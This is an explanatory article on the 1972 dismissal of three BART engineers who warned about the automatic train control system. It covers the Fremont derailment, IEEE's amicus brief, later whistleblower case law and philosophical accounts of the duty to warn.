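# The BART engineers' whistleblowing case (1972) as a precedent for AI engineers' duty to warn

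## What happened to the three engineers at BART?

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) is an electric commuter railway that links San Francisco with the cities and suburbs east of the bay. In March 1972, six months before it carried its first paying passengers, BART's management fired three engineers: Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder. Their managers had dismissed their doubts about the equipment that would drive the trains, so they had gone to a member of the board of directors. In October a train ran off the end of the line at Fremont, and state investigators later found many of the weaknesses the three had complained of. The computer scientist Stephen Unger writes in his encyclopedia entry *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* that the affair was a major teaching tool in engineering ethics courses over the following decades.

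Four terms recur in discussions of the case. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of danger or wrongdoing, outside the normal chain of command, to someone who can act on it. Going to a company director counts under this definition, though some people reserve the word for disclosures to the press or the public. A duty to warn means that an engineer who knows of a serious danger to the public must report it, even against the employer's wishes. A right to warn is weaker and means that an employee who chooses to report such a danger must not be punished. BART staff now have a right of this kind because California law bars retaliation against those who report improper activity, according to the BART Office of the Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection* page. At-will employment is the US default rule that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason.

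### Who was responsible for the train controls

California's legislature created the transit district in 1957. By the time of the firings, a board of 12 appointed directors governed it, four each from Alameda, Contra Costa and San Francisco counties. The board had hired a consortium of three engineering firms, Parsons Brinckerhoff-Tudor-Bechtel (PBTB), to design the railway and supervise its construction. BART's own engineers checked on construction, approved design changes and looked into problems.

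In practice, the staff had little control over the consortium. PBTB reported directly to the board, according to Hickman's *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (1994), a study of what designers of automated highways could learn from the railway. Hickman writes that most researchers regard this delegation of nearly all technical work, with so little oversight, as the worst mistake in BART's development. The state's Public Utilities Commission had legal authority over safety but almost no experience with transit systems.

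In 1967 the Westinghouse Electric Corporation won the contract for automatic train control (ATC), the equipment that set the trains' speed, spacing and stops without a driver's commands. According to Roberts in *BART History*, a text credited to a local newspaper reporter, Westinghouse's bid of $26.1 million was $3 million below the next one, and the law required BART to take the lowest. Westinghouse had no prototype. PBTB had built a test track where suppliers could try out their products, but Hickman notes that the results had little influence on who won contracts.

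*Reliability Improvement of BART Vehicle Train Control* (Turner, 1978) lists ATC's three jobs as protection (keeping trains apart and under a safe speed), operation (driving them close to that speed and stopping them at platforms) and supervision (dispatching trains and adjusting the timetable). A Westinghouse paper filed with Roberts's history explains how protection worked. The designers divided the track into blocks of 200 to 1,000 feet and ran an electric current through the rails of each one. A train's wheels and axles short-circuited the current, so the equipment treated a block as occupied when the current failed to arrive, and lowered the speed limit in the blocks behind it, down to zero in the nearest. Coils at the front of each train picked up a coded signal, repeated three times a second, for one of eight speeds from zero to 80 miles per hour. If valid codes stopped coming, the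 power cut out and the brakes went on.

Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe because the train should stop when a part breaks. Such a fault only delays passengers. The dangerous faults are the ones the design doesn't catch, where a train runs faster than it should or the equipment registers an occupied block as empty.

### What the engineers complained about

Hjortsvang had worked since 1966 as a systems engineer in BART's maintenance section, and had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group that was developing the ATC computers. From April 1969 he sent his superiors five memos. Unger (1973), in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, reconstructed the memos' content from some 40 letters, reports and news articles. Hjortsvang's main point was that BART had nobody responsible for making sure the separately built parts of the control system would work together, and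 that it relied on PBTB, which was not set up for the task either. He also thought the safety requirements were too vague to enforce. He said in a 1974 interview that BART was "specifying Utopia" and that a term such as "fail-safe operation" did not specify how safe the railway had to be.

In one of his reports, Hjortsvang predicted that the system in full operation would have a mean time between failures of three and a half hours, with each failure stopping a train. BART's service day at opening lasted 14 hours, from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m., so his forecast implied an average of four stoppages a day. This assumes the figure covers the whole network, as Unger's wording suggests. If Hjortsvang meant each train separately, a fleet of 30 would have had 120 stoppages a day. Even four a day was serious, because a train could go no faster than 25 miles per hour after a fail-safe stop, and with few sidings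 on the lines, it often had to travel a long way at that speed with other trains held up behind it.

Blankenzee, a programmer analyst who joined Hjortsvang in 1971, was worried about the computer system. Engineers began simulator tests on 14 June 1971 and saw repeated computer failures. They had no successful run until 18 October. The dates come from newspaper reports of the time, which Konstantis and Tsakalakis used in *Integrating perspectives from engineering ethics into the study of technology* (2024).

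Bruder worked in a different part of the organisation, as an electrical engineer in the construction section, where he had monitored contractors since 1969. He objected to the "unprofessional" way BART and PBTB supervised the installation and testing of control and communications equipment. He also thought the opening dates BART was giving the public were plainly unrealistic.

None of the three engineers got a written answer. Blankenzee told the *Contra Costa Times* that their superiors gave only vague verbal acknowledgements and warned them to "watch out" or they would be "labeled as troublemakers". They also heard that top management was not interested.

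### From the boardroom to the dismissals

In November 1971 the engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, one of the four directors from Contra Costa County, and gave him written material, including a memo by Hjortsvang on system engineering. Helix spoke with two other directors, then gave a report on the concerns to the whole board and BART's top managers.

Edward Burfine, a consulting engineer, also examined the criticisms and agreed with them. Unger could not establish whether Helix, the three engineers or both had hired him. Helix said that the engineers had, and that Burfine's confirmation persuaded him to look into the matter. If Helix was right, the three had sought an outside check on their judgement before asking a director to rely on it.

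The dispute then reached the newspapers. Accounts differ on who was responsible, which matters because management treated the leak as the engineers' offence. According to Hjortsvang, BART's general manager, B. R. Stokes, accused them of disloyalty for giving the press a critical report. Hjortsvang denied it, saying that they had given their papers only to Helix and that he had thought publicity was the worst thing that could happen to their proposals. Unger names Helix as the person who released the story. Helix said that the matter "automatically became public" once it was scheduled for a hearing. Justin Roberts, the *Contra Costa Times* reporter who covered the story, provided a small piece of independent evidence in Bruder's favour. He told Unger that he had tried to draw Bruder out some months before the firings and that Bruder had politely refused to talk. On balance the evidence points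 to Helix, though most of it comes from people who sympathised with the engineers.

The board held a public meeting on 24 February 1972 (Unger says it may have been the 25th). Burfine presented the criticisms, and representatives of PBTB and Westinghouse defended their work. The directors then sided with management by ten votes to two. One of Unger's sources gives eight to two, which would mean that two of the 12 directors were absent or did not vote.

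Helix had not publicly named his informants, and the three engineers had falsely told management that they were not behind his intervention. Management identified them within days. According to Konstantis and Tsakalakis, it told Hjortsvang and Blankenzee on 2 March to resign or be fired, and told Bruder the same on 3 March. Unger dates all three dismissals to 3 March. The engineers refused to resign, and management fired them immediately. They asked for hearings and a written statement of the charges but got neither.

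The record is one-sided because BART's managers said little about the dismissals. When Unger wrote to three managers in 1973, only one replied, and he declined to explain the dismissals because of pending legal action. Gordon Friedlander, a staff writer for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, asked top management for its view the following year and got no reply. The main exception is *Divided Loyalties*, a 1980 book by Robert Anderson and three colleagues, which a comment in Unger's encyclopedia entry describes as mainly presenting management's point of view.

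### The Fremont accident and the investigations

When BART opened its first line on 11 September 1972, it did not trust the ATC to keep trains apart. Tests that summer had shown that the equipment sometimes failed to detect an unpowered car standing on the track. BART and the Public Utilities Commission therefore agreed on a manual backup, in which platform supervisors telephoned ahead to check that the track was clear for the next two stations before they released a train.

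Three weeks later, on 2 October, a two-car train entered Fremont station too fast, ran past the end of the platform and went through a sand barrier. One car stopped on a dirt slope. Roberts mentions a few bruised passengers, Unger mentions several injured ones, and a chronology from BART's press office lists no injuries.

Accounts also differ on which part failed. In an encyclopedia entry, Unger blames a short circuit in a transistor, while BART's website cites "a computer failure". The technical press of the time was more exact. Friedlander (1975) reported in *Fixing BART* that a crystal oscillator in the train's automatic operating equipment had sent the wrong speed command, and Roberts also traces the accident to "a tiny crystal". An oscillator of this type produces a steady electrical frequency. In the on-board circuits that Turner described some years later, a frequency of this kind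 represents the commanded speed, and the equipment compares it with a frequency from the train's speedometer. A wrong frequency therefore commands the wrong speed. Turner classes the event as an "unsafe failure", the kind that fail-safe design was supposed to prevent.

A 1971 hazard analysis of the ATC equipment had listed, among several critical deficiencies, the possibility that a train might act on a higher speed command than it should. Hickman reports that PBTB had not followed this up by the time of the accident. As far as their complaints are known, the three engineers had not predicted this fault. Hjortsvang had forecast frequent stoppages, which a fail-safe system produces when its parts break down, whereas the train at Fremont failed to stop. The accident still made the engineers' general distrust of the system look well founded, and writers on the case often present it as proof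 that they were right.

The official inquiries offer better support for the engineers. On 9 November 1972 California's Legislative Analyst, A. A. Post, published an investigation of BART's safety and contracts that started from a report by the California Society of Professional Engineers. The Post report described several instances of mismanagement and did not mention the three engineers. According to Hickman, who draws on it heavily, fewer than half of the cars had been adequately tested in the yard before service began, and none had undergone a complete test of its ATC equipment. Bruder had complained of almost exactly this. Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* also covered a report by the research firm Battelle, which identified unsafe conditions that could arise if several circuits in the train detection system failed at once.

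The state senate commissioned a panel of three senior engineers, Bernard Oliver, C. Lovell and W. Brobeck, who reported on 31 January 1973. They too judged the ATC's engineering to be below standard. Oliver, a past president of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote separately to a vice president of Westinghouse, listing poor decisions that suggested to him that the design "did not enjoy the attention of your top people". BART later modified its equipment based on the panel's analysis.

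Later findings also supported Hjortsvang's point about organisation. Hickman found that neither BART nor PBTB had made any person or group specifically responsible for systems engineering, and argued that such a group would have helped to anticipate hazards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, studied the derailment in *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* and came to a related conclusion, advising the industry to replace the fail-safe concept with organised safety management. It also formally recommended that every new transit authority make someone responsible for safety at the earliest possible stage of planning.

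Hjortsvang's forecast is harder to check. As late as 1975, about 40% of BART's cars were out of service on an average day because of failed components, and equipment failures forced passengers off trains at least seven times as often as on comparable railways. He expected this kind of trouble, but neither figure measures the hours between stoppages.

The evidence on Blankenzee's complaint is more mixed. The train detection faults and the Fremont accident arose in equipment along the track and on the trains, not in the central computer. From late 1973, BART used that computer as an extra safeguard to keep trains apart, and by BART's own account this worked almost flawlessly. Programmers may have fixed by then whatever had kept failing in the simulator in 1971.

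In November 1974 BART itself sued its contractors PBTB, Westinghouse and two other companies for more than $200 million, alleging that the equipment was faulty in design and manufacture.

### The engineers after BART

The three men took between one and two years to get their careers back on track. Unger writes that, looking back, they felt they could not have justified any other course of action. Helix credited them for the improvements BART had made since, and said he was willing to testify for them. He believed BART had fired them as punishment for the issues they had raised.

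In 1973 the three engineers sued BART for $885,000, claiming breach of contract and the loss of constitutional rights. Blankenzee asked for $615,000, including $500,000 for interference with his search for work. He alleged that BART officials had told prospective employers on three occasions that he was a troublemaker, and that each time he had failed to get the job. The rest was for damage to his reputation, lost pay and the cost of looking for a new job. Hjortsvang sought $140,000 and Bruder $130,000, on similar grounds and for the distress the dismissals had caused them.

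The Superior Court of Alameda County scheduled the trial for 25 October 1974. Friedlander (1974) wrote in *The case of the three engineers vs. BART*, an *IEEE Spectrum* article, that the outcome might set a historic precedent. The case ended without a verdict because the engineers settled early in 1975, shortly after IEEE filed a brief.

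## What did the engineering societies do for them?

Two professional societies took up the three engineers' case, but neither got any of them reinstated. The California Society of Professional Engineers (CSPE) prompted the state legislature to investigate BART, but it did little for the men themselves and withdrew towards the end of 1972. IEEE later gave the court a legal argument that could have protected engineers well beyond BART.

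### The California society's inquiry

Bruder was a licensed professional engineer and a member of CSPE's Diablo Chapter. On 23 February 1972, just before BART's public board meeting, he called the society's president, William F. Jones, to ask for support. Jones asked the chapter for help, and Roy Anderson and Gilbert Verdugo of the chapter reviewed the complaints and found them essentially correct.

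After the dismissals, Jones tried to reach Stokes, BART's general manager, but never got through. He spoke instead to the chief engineer, David Hammond, who was surprised that CSPE was interested. BART's top managers declined to meet the society. Unger quotes a CSPE document in which Jones said he was convinced that the three "acted in the best interest of the public welfare".

CSPE then sent the state senate a report by Anderson on 19 June 1972, and at about the same time the Diablo Chapter circulated a petition for a legislative investigation. These efforts led to the Post report. But the petition did not mention the dismissals, and CSPE took some first steps towards a court action for the three engineers but never followed through.

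In November 1972 several CSPE officers charged the Diablo Chapter with unethical conduct. They claimed that its investigation had broken the clause in the society's code against criticising other engineers. One of the officers was Jones, who had asked for the investigation. Unger's encyclopedia entry, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, gives no reason for Jones's change of mind. The committee that heard the charge recommended rejecting it. CSPE's board agreed, and commended the chapter for its efforts to protect the public.

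The society still faded out of the affair by the end of the year. Unger suggests that members who worked for the firms in PBTB put pressure on it. That is plausible, but he says only "apparently" and names nobody. In *Ethical professionals without support*, Anderson (1974) drew on the chapter's experience to ask whether engineering societies as then constituted could protect engineers who acted on their professional ethics. He concluded that "the answer probably is no".

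### How IEEE came to intervene

IEEE's constitution limited it to technical activities until 1972, when more than 80% of members voted to add professional activities, which concerned members' working lives. In September 1973, Unger described the BART case in the newsletter of IEEE's Committee on Social Implications of Technology (CSIT).

The following March, CSIT unanimously passed a resolution asking IEEE's board of directors to set up a permanent system to support engineers who had put their careers at risk by acting ethically and, in the meantime, to intervene for the three BART engineers. Another IEEE committee, on ethics and employment practices, had a subcommittee review Unger's file and then endorsed CSIT's position.

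The board responded by commissioning an amicus curiae brief, a legal argument given to a court by someone who is not a party to the case. Frank Cummings, a lawyer who advised IEEE's US committee, drafted the final version with Jill Cummings. IEEE filed it on 9 January 1975, eleven weeks after the trial had been due to start.

### The argument of the brief

IEEE's board wanted the brief to set out general principles without siding directly with the engineers. IEEE therefore took no position on whether the trains were unsafe or why BART had fired the three.

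IEEE's lawyers started from the profession's codes of ethics, which oblige an engineer to protect the public. They argued that an engineer's employment contract contains this duty as an implied term, which is one that a court reads into a contract although nobody wrote it down. By this reasoning, an employer who fires an engineer for honouring the term has broken the contract.

IEEE asked the judge to instruct the jury that an employer breached an engineer's contract if it fired the engineer "solely or in substantial part" for "bona fide efforts" to follow the profession's recognised ethics on public safety. Walter Elden, a retired engineer who later served on IEEE's ethics committees, reproduces the wording in his memoir on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*. The test would have helped the three engineers because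 they would not have had to prove that their warnings were BART's only motive for firing them. "Bona fide" also suggests that they needed to have been honest about the danger but not necessarily right. IEEE wanted the rule to apply to private employers as well as public ones.

The last step of the argument is the most open to challenge. An engineer's promise to protect the public is different from an employer's promise to keep the engineer on afterwards, and an at-will employer normally makes no such promise. The court would have had to accept that hiring an engineer implies both promises. The best reason to accept this is that an engineer could otherwise be fired for performing a duty under the contract.

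A dismissed worker can also sue under the public policy exception, which bars employers from firing even an at-will worker for a reason that violates established public policy. Courts usually treat such a dismissal as a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. *IEEE Ethics*, an IEEE Spectrum article on the society's record, presents the brief as an application of this exception, but the proposed instruction mentions only breach of contract.

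Whether a claim is in contract or tort affects how much money a worker can recover. For a broken employment contract, a court generally awards lost pay. In tort, it can also compensate for distress and add punitive damages to deter employers from repeating the conduct. More than half of the money the three engineers claimed was for interference with Blankenzee's search for work. He would have had trouble recovering that under IEEE's contract theory, even if the judge had adopted it in full.

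### Why the case ended without a precedent

Shortly after IEEE filed the brief, BART offered the engineers a settlement, reportedly $75,000, about 8% of what they had sued for. Unger writes that they accepted because they were short of money and unsure of winning. Their false denial to management had also weakened their case.

No judge ruled on the brief, so it set no precedent. Elden believes a trial might have produced a landmark decision. That seems optimistic, because the Alameda court was a trial court, whose rulings did not bind other judges. IEEE's theory could have become law only if one side had appealed and a higher court had adopted it.

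According to the IEEE Spectrum article, IEEE's commitment in filing the brief led to the settlement. Unger's list of causes does not rule this out, because it explains why the engineers accepted the offer, not why BART made it. But the only evidence for the brief's influence is that the offer came soon afterwards. BART also had another reason to avoid a trial. Two months earlier it had sued its contractors over faulty equipment, and in court it would have had to defend firing three people who had warned it about the same project. The small sum also does not suggest that BART was afraid of losing. Elden edited the article for a group that wants IEEE to resume this kind of support, so he had an interest in showing that it had worked. The brief may have helped, but there is little reason to think it was decisive.

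### What later courts made of professional codes

The law on such dismissals was unsettled when IEEE filed. In 1974 a New Hampshire court had let a woman sue for breach of contract after she lost her job for refusing to date her foreman. That same year a Pennsylvania court rejected the claim of a steel company salesman who had told management that a new product was dangerous. His case was closer to the BART engineers', except that the court thought him unqualified to make technical judgements.

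The Supreme Court of New Jersey cited both decisions in its survey of the law in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the case that Unger says took the principle of IEEE's brief further. Grace Pierce, a doctor, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho. She objected to developing a diarrhoea medicine for infants, children and the elderly that contained saccharin, whose safety was then in dispute. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

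The court ruled that even an at-will worker can sue over a dismissal that violates "a clear mandate of public policy". It looked for such policy mainly in legislation, regulations and court decisions, but added that a professional code might express it "in certain instances". A code that served only the profession's own interests would probably not be enough. The worker could sue in contract, in tort or both, but could get punitive damages only in tort. The contract claim resembled IEEE's theory because it relied on the employer's implied promise not to fire someone for refusing to violate public policy.

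Pierce still lost. She had relied on the Hippocratic oath, and the judges found its language too general to forbid research that could not reach patients without government approval. She had also called saccharin controversial, not harmful. The majority feared "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project went ahead. Justice Pashman accepted the new rule but dissented from the result. He thought that more detailed codes, such as the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research, gave her enough of a case to go to trial, but the majority answered that she had not invoked them.

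The BART engineers could have pointed to a more specific duty than Pierce did, since the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers required them to notify "the proper authority" of dangers to the public. But the New Jersey court had in mind employees who refuse to do something wrong, and the three at BART had reported a danger without refusing any work.

In a later New Jersey case, a nurse named Hitesman sued under the state's whistleblower statute and cited the American Nurses Association's code of ethics. The appeal court ruled that the code applied to him, not to the facility that employed him. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the state's supreme court agreed that the code must govern the employer. Engineering codes have the same limitation because they bind engineers, not the companies that hire them.

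In California, where the BART engineers had sued, the courts protected workers on a different basis. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of California's *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980). Gordon Tameny said that the oil company had fired him after 15 years for refusing to help it fix petrol prices. The company conceded that such a worker could sue for breach of contract but denied that he could sue in tort. The court held that he could, because an employer's duty not to punish someone for refusing to commit a crime comes from the law, not from any promise in the contract. The decision built on a 1959 California case about a union employee who had refused to commit perjury. It gave workers a stronger remedy than the one in IEEE's brief, but Tameny's claim rested on criminal law, not professional ethics.

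The Supreme Court of California's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998) is closer to the facts at BART. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and complained to his managers and the company president that Ralee was shipping parts that had failed inspection. He never went to an outside agency. Ralee dismissed him when it closed the night shift, but kept some inspectors with less experience. The court let his lawsuit go ahead. It required the public policy behind such a claim to be "tethered to" a constitution or a statute, and decided that federal air safety regulations qualified because Congress had authorised them. Green had to show only that he had reasonable grounds for suspecting that Ralee had broken the law.

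The judges discussed professional codes only briefly. They cited a 1994 decision that let a company's in-house lawyer sue after being fired for obeying the profession's rules of conduct. The state bar had adopted those rules under a statute, and the court had approved them. IEEE's code has no such backing, so to bring a similar claim in California, an engineer needs a law or regulation that expresses the same policy as the code. Under this rule, the BART engineers would have had to find one that covered the safety of train controls.

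Accounts of these cases sometimes include David Monts, an engineer at the University of Louisiana who reported safety risks in the upkeep of its buildings and plant. IEEE records that he won its public interest award in 2003 but mentions no court ruling, so his case adds nothing to the legal theory. Unger writes that later courts have used the concepts in the brief. They have used the general idea that an employer can wrong an at-will worker by firing them, but the specific claim that a professional code is enough to protect an engineer's job has had much less success.

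### IEEE's support for its own members

IEEE did not act on CSIT's other request until 1978, when it set up a Member Conduct Committee that could discipline members who broke the code of ethics and recommend help for those whose jobs were at risk because they had followed it. CSIT also gave Hjortsvang, Bruder and Blankenzee the first Award for Outstanding Service in the Public Interest, with a certificate and $750 each. IEEE later named the award after Carl Barus, who had chaired the awards committee.

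Virginia Edgerton, who worked on a new computer system for dispatching police in New York City, was the first member to ask for support. She warned in a memo that the system might slow the response to emergency calls, and she lost her job. CSIT investigated, and the Member Conduct Committee then reviewed its work and reached much the same conclusions. IEEE agreed to support her and publish the reports, although only CSIT's newsletter printed them in full. The city did not rehire her or acknowledge any problem, according to *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*, IEEE Spectrum's profile of Elden.

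The committee did almost nothing more for nearly 20 years. In the mid-1990s a new Ethics Committee, chaired by Unger, opened an ethics hotline on which volunteers advised members. One caller was Salvador Castro, whose employer had fired him after he reported a design defect in an infant incubator. A medical engineer from IEEE examined the complaint and thought it had merit. The board voted to support Castro and to enter his lawsuit once it had progressed far enough. Elden's memoir suggests this happened in about 1997. IEEE Spectrum dates it to 1988, but the hotline did not exist then.

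Castro's case was still before a Pennsylvania court in 2021. An IEEE page from 2003 or later lists the BART brief as the only one the society had filed in support of an engineer, although it had approved several others.

IEEE closed the hotline in 1998 and stopped its other ethical support around the same time. Unger complained that the executive committee had acted on "what appear to be unsubstantiated grounds" and had rejected its own task force's advice to reopen the line. He also had to leave the room while IEEE's lawyer gave an opinion, so fear of legal liability may have played a part. Elden blames leaders who took the employers' point of view. He recalls a former IEEE president telling the Member Conduct Committee that the society should keep out of ethical conflicts between engineers and their employers. Elden is not a neutral witness, because he says his own employer forced him out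 in 1974 for promoting professional ethics.

The former president's view later became a formal rule. According to *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (Elden, 2015), the board added a line to the operating manual in 2005 that barred the ethics committee from "employee-employer disputes". A senior staff manager told Elden that this included disputes about ethics. Under IEEE's bylaws, members were still supposed to send the committee their requests for support, including those with allegations against employers. Elden argued that the restriction was void because the bylaws outrank the manual.

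He also pointed out that in all three of its major cases, IEEE had stepped in only after the employer fired the engineer. He wanted it to act earlier, and took up a 1998 proposal by Martha Sloan, a former IEEE president, for a service offering advice, mediation and a panel to hear disputes. He hoped to write the service into IEEE's constitution, which the board cannot change without a vote of the members.

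In 2017 Elden, Unger and others formed the Concerned Ethics Volunteers to press for these changes. Over the next few years IEEE added commitments on privacy and harassment to its code of ethics and changed how people report violations. Those reforms deal mainly with members' own conduct and do not by themselves help an engineer whose employer has retaliated.

It is unclear how much help a dismissed member could expect from IEEE in 2026. Elden writes in *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society* that ethics advice and support resumed in 2022, but he does not say what IEEE offers or whether it has repealed the 2005 restriction. Writing after Unger's death in July 2023, he still hopes for a new board that will not refuse the support the bylaws promise.

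## Did the engineers have a duty to warn, and did they warn in the right way?

Professional codes did little to help dismissed engineers in court, but they set out the conflict that made BART a standard case in engineering ethics courses. Engineers had a duty to be loyal to their employer and a duty to protect the public, and by late 1971 the three men believed they could no longer fulfill both. The case is also useful for teaching because nobody died. After a fatal disaster, students can easily conclude that someone should have spoken up, but with BART they have to judge the warning by what the engineers knew when they gave it. IEICE's *BART開発問題と IEEE* ("The BART development problem and IEEE"), a teaching text from a Japanese society of electronics engineers, asks students what to do when a code's clause on public safety conflicts with its clauses on loyalty to employers and colleagues.

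### What the codes required

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had the most explicit code. It required an engineer to regard his duty to the public welfare as "paramount" and to notify the proper authority of "any observed conditions which endanger public safety and health". But it also required him to serve his employer as "a faithful agent or trustee" and to keep its business and technical information confidential.

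NSPE's ethics board usually put safety first when these clauses conflicted. In *Public Welfare*, a 1976 opinion, a company told a consultant not to write up his finding that its waste would pollute a river. The board decided that he had to inform the state authority despite the confidentiality clause. An older NSPE opinion dealt with a hypothetical case very like BART, in which a manufacturer shipped a "completely automated mass transportation system" that had failed its final tests. Under that opinion, the responsible engineer had to exhaust every appeal within the company, tell his employer his plans, and then warn the customer and the authorities. He had firmer evidence than the three BART engineers, who worked for the customer and had no failed final test to cite.

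It is less clear whom the code bound. Bruder belonged to the California society, but Hjortsvang was a senior member of IEEE, and IEEE's instruction to "speak out against abuses" comes from its 1974 code. Unger also judged the three men's conduct by employment guidelines that IEEE published in May 1973, 14 months after the firings. So only Bruder had clearly accepted a written duty to warn, and the other two men's duty has to come from ordinary morality.

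The code also forbade engineers to damage a colleague's reputation "maliciously or falsely" or to "indiscriminately criticize another engineer's work in public". CSPE officers later used a clause of this kind against the Diablo Chapter. The NSPE board enforced the clause, and in one case found that an engineer had violated NSPE's code by publicly naming another as unethical. But it read "indiscriminately" narrowly. When a college teacher complained about an accreditation report, the board replied that criticism could be mistaken without being indiscriminate. Under the clause, employed engineers could also review other people's work when their job required it, as Bruder's did, and anyone who suspected unethical practice was to inform the proper authority. BART therefore had little ground under the clause for complaint against three men who had taken their criticisms privately to a director.

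The duty to report covered only safety. In 1982 NSPE's board considered an engineer who objected to a defence subcontractor's costs and delays, and decided that he had an ethical right to continue his campaign but no obligation to do so. The board warned that such a person might have to "pay the price of loss of employment", so the right did not protect his job. The complaints at BART concerned both management and safety. Bruder objected to unrealistic opening dates, which was mainly a management issue, and to careless testing, which was a safety issue.

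### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a test that separates what an engineer may do from what an engineer must do. His wording appears on a teaching page by Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
3. they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

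They are obliged to go public only if, in addition:

4. they have documents that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

Konstantis and Tsakalakis apply a version of this test to BART, find all five conditions met and conclude that whistleblowing would have been "morally required". Their findings on harm and on reports to superiors are well supported. Hjortsvang's best-known forecast was about stoppages, but a control fault on a train built for 80 miles per hour could kill people. He had also been writing memos since 1969.

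The engineers left a small gap in their use of internal channels. They had complained to their superiors, including the superintendents Ed Wargin and Charles Kramer, but they apparently did not take their case to the general manager, Stokes, before they went to Helix. They had heard that top management was not interested, which was a reasonable excuse, though a strict reader of De George could say they had skipped a step.

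The evidence is harder to assess. Konstantis and Tsakalakis mention only that the engineers had documents supporting their claims, which is less than De George asks for. In November 1971 the three had Hjortsvang's memos and forecast, four months of failed simulator runs and what Bruder had seen of the contractors' work. Burfine examined the criticisms and agreed with them, but the engineers may have been paying him. Most of the directors were unconvinced, but they were not impartial either, because they were responsible for the project and had just heard its contractors defend it. The reviewers from CSPE were more independent, although they came from Bruder's own chapter and started too late to influence the board's vote.

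The official inquiries of 1972 and 1973 went much further and showed that the engineers were largely right, but the inquiries drew on evidence that the three men did not have. The engineers' evidence in 1971 was probably enough to convince an impartial person that BART needed an independent review, but probably not enough to show that the trains were unsafe.

It was reasonable for the engineers to ask for a review. When Virginia Edgerton warned about New York's police dispatching computer a few years later, she wanted only a study of whether it would slow down. IEEE's president, Jerome Suran, said at her award ceremony that the society was honouring her courage and that her technical judgement might be wrong. An engineer who sees one part of a large system can reasonably ask for a review on limited evidence, at least while the warning stays with people who can check it. A warning to the press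 needs better evidence, because a false alarm can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it.

Of De George's requirements, the three BART engineers most clearly failed the one for strong evidence that publicity would work. They had none, and Hjortsvang even expected publicity to hurt their proposals. Konstantis and Tsakalakis paraphrase a version of this requirement from a textbook by Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, in which the whistleblower need only have weighed the drawbacks and decided that disclosure is the best way to prevent the harm. Almost any sincere whistleblower could meet that. A later version, which IEICE gives its students, requires good reason to believe that disclosure will bring change, with a chance of success that justifies the personal risk. It is doubtful that the engineers met that either, since only one of the 12 directors was sympathetic.

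The disclosure eventually helped bring about a state investigation and changes to the equipment. But this happened through a professional society and a legislature that the engineers had not approached when they went to Helix, and it didn't prevent the Fremont accident. By De George's wording, the engineers would have been permitted to go public if going to Helix had exhausted the internal channels, but they were not obliged to.

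The usual defence of the success condition is that nobody has to make a huge sacrifice for other people when it is unlikely to do any good. Bruder said something similar in 1974: "An engineer should not have to be either a hero or a martyr". NSPE's code, however, required an engineer to report a danger even when reporting was unlikely to help. The two standards are compatible if they apply to different acts. Telling a responsible authority is less drastic than telling the newspapers, so it makes sense to require it on weaker evidence and with less confidence that it will work. Bruder could therefore have had a duty to tell someone in authority without having a duty to tell the public.

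### Davis's objection

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that conditions like De George's fit few real cases. Whistleblowers often expose wrongs that threaten no serious physical harm, they suffer badly for it, and they rarely prevent the harm they warn about. The Australian researcher Brian Martin supported the last two points when he told Kumagai (*The Whistle-Blower's Dilemma*, 2004) that hardly any of the hundreds of whistleblowers he had interviewed had both escaped reprisals and changed the situation. Almost nobody would have a duty to warn if that duty depended on strong evidence that the warning would succeed.

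Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. According to a summary by CIO Wiki, he thinks whistleblowing is mainly a way to avoid taking part in a wrong, and only secondarily a way to prevent it. In his view, employees must speak up when they believe that their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent. These beliefs must also be justified and true, but the duty doesn't depend on the chance of success.

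The strength of the duty to warn differs among the three engineers. Bruder's is the clearest because he monitored the contractors. If he had kept quiet, his work would have helped to put badly tested equipment into service. Hjortsvang was less directly involved, since he worked in maintenance and his main complaint was about a gap in BART's organisation, not his own work. Still, he would have been helping to run a railway whose safety requirements he thought too vague to enforce, and later investigators agreed with him about the organisation. Blankenzee's duty is the most doubtful. He was involved closely enough through his work on the computer system, but it is uncertain whether the faults he saw in 1971 endangered passengers or were ordinary trouble in unfinished software.

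Davis's theory also applies only to people who still work for the organisation, which awkwardly implies that the engineers' duty ended when BART fired them in March 1972. The firing changed neither the risk to passengers nor what the engineers knew about it. Complicity explains well why Bruder had a stronger reason to speak than an outsider with the same information, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation of a duty meant to keep people safe.

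### Was telling a director an internal disclosure?

The entry on whistleblowing in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports made inside an organisation, to supervisory authorities, and to the public through the media, and finds that public reports raise the most ethical questions. Helix sat on BART's governing board, so the engineers were reporting internally when they told him. De George also treats the board as an internal channel to try before going public. On this view, De George's conditions for going public never applied to what the engineers did, because they had not yet gone public.

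BART was a public agency, and Helix could hardly pursue the matter without a hearing. The engineers asked him for confidentiality, probably sincerely, but they could have foreseen that the story would get out, so they had reason to be careful about their facts before they approached him. The disclosure was still internal, because a director of a public body must be able to hear from its staff without treating them as if they had called a reporter.

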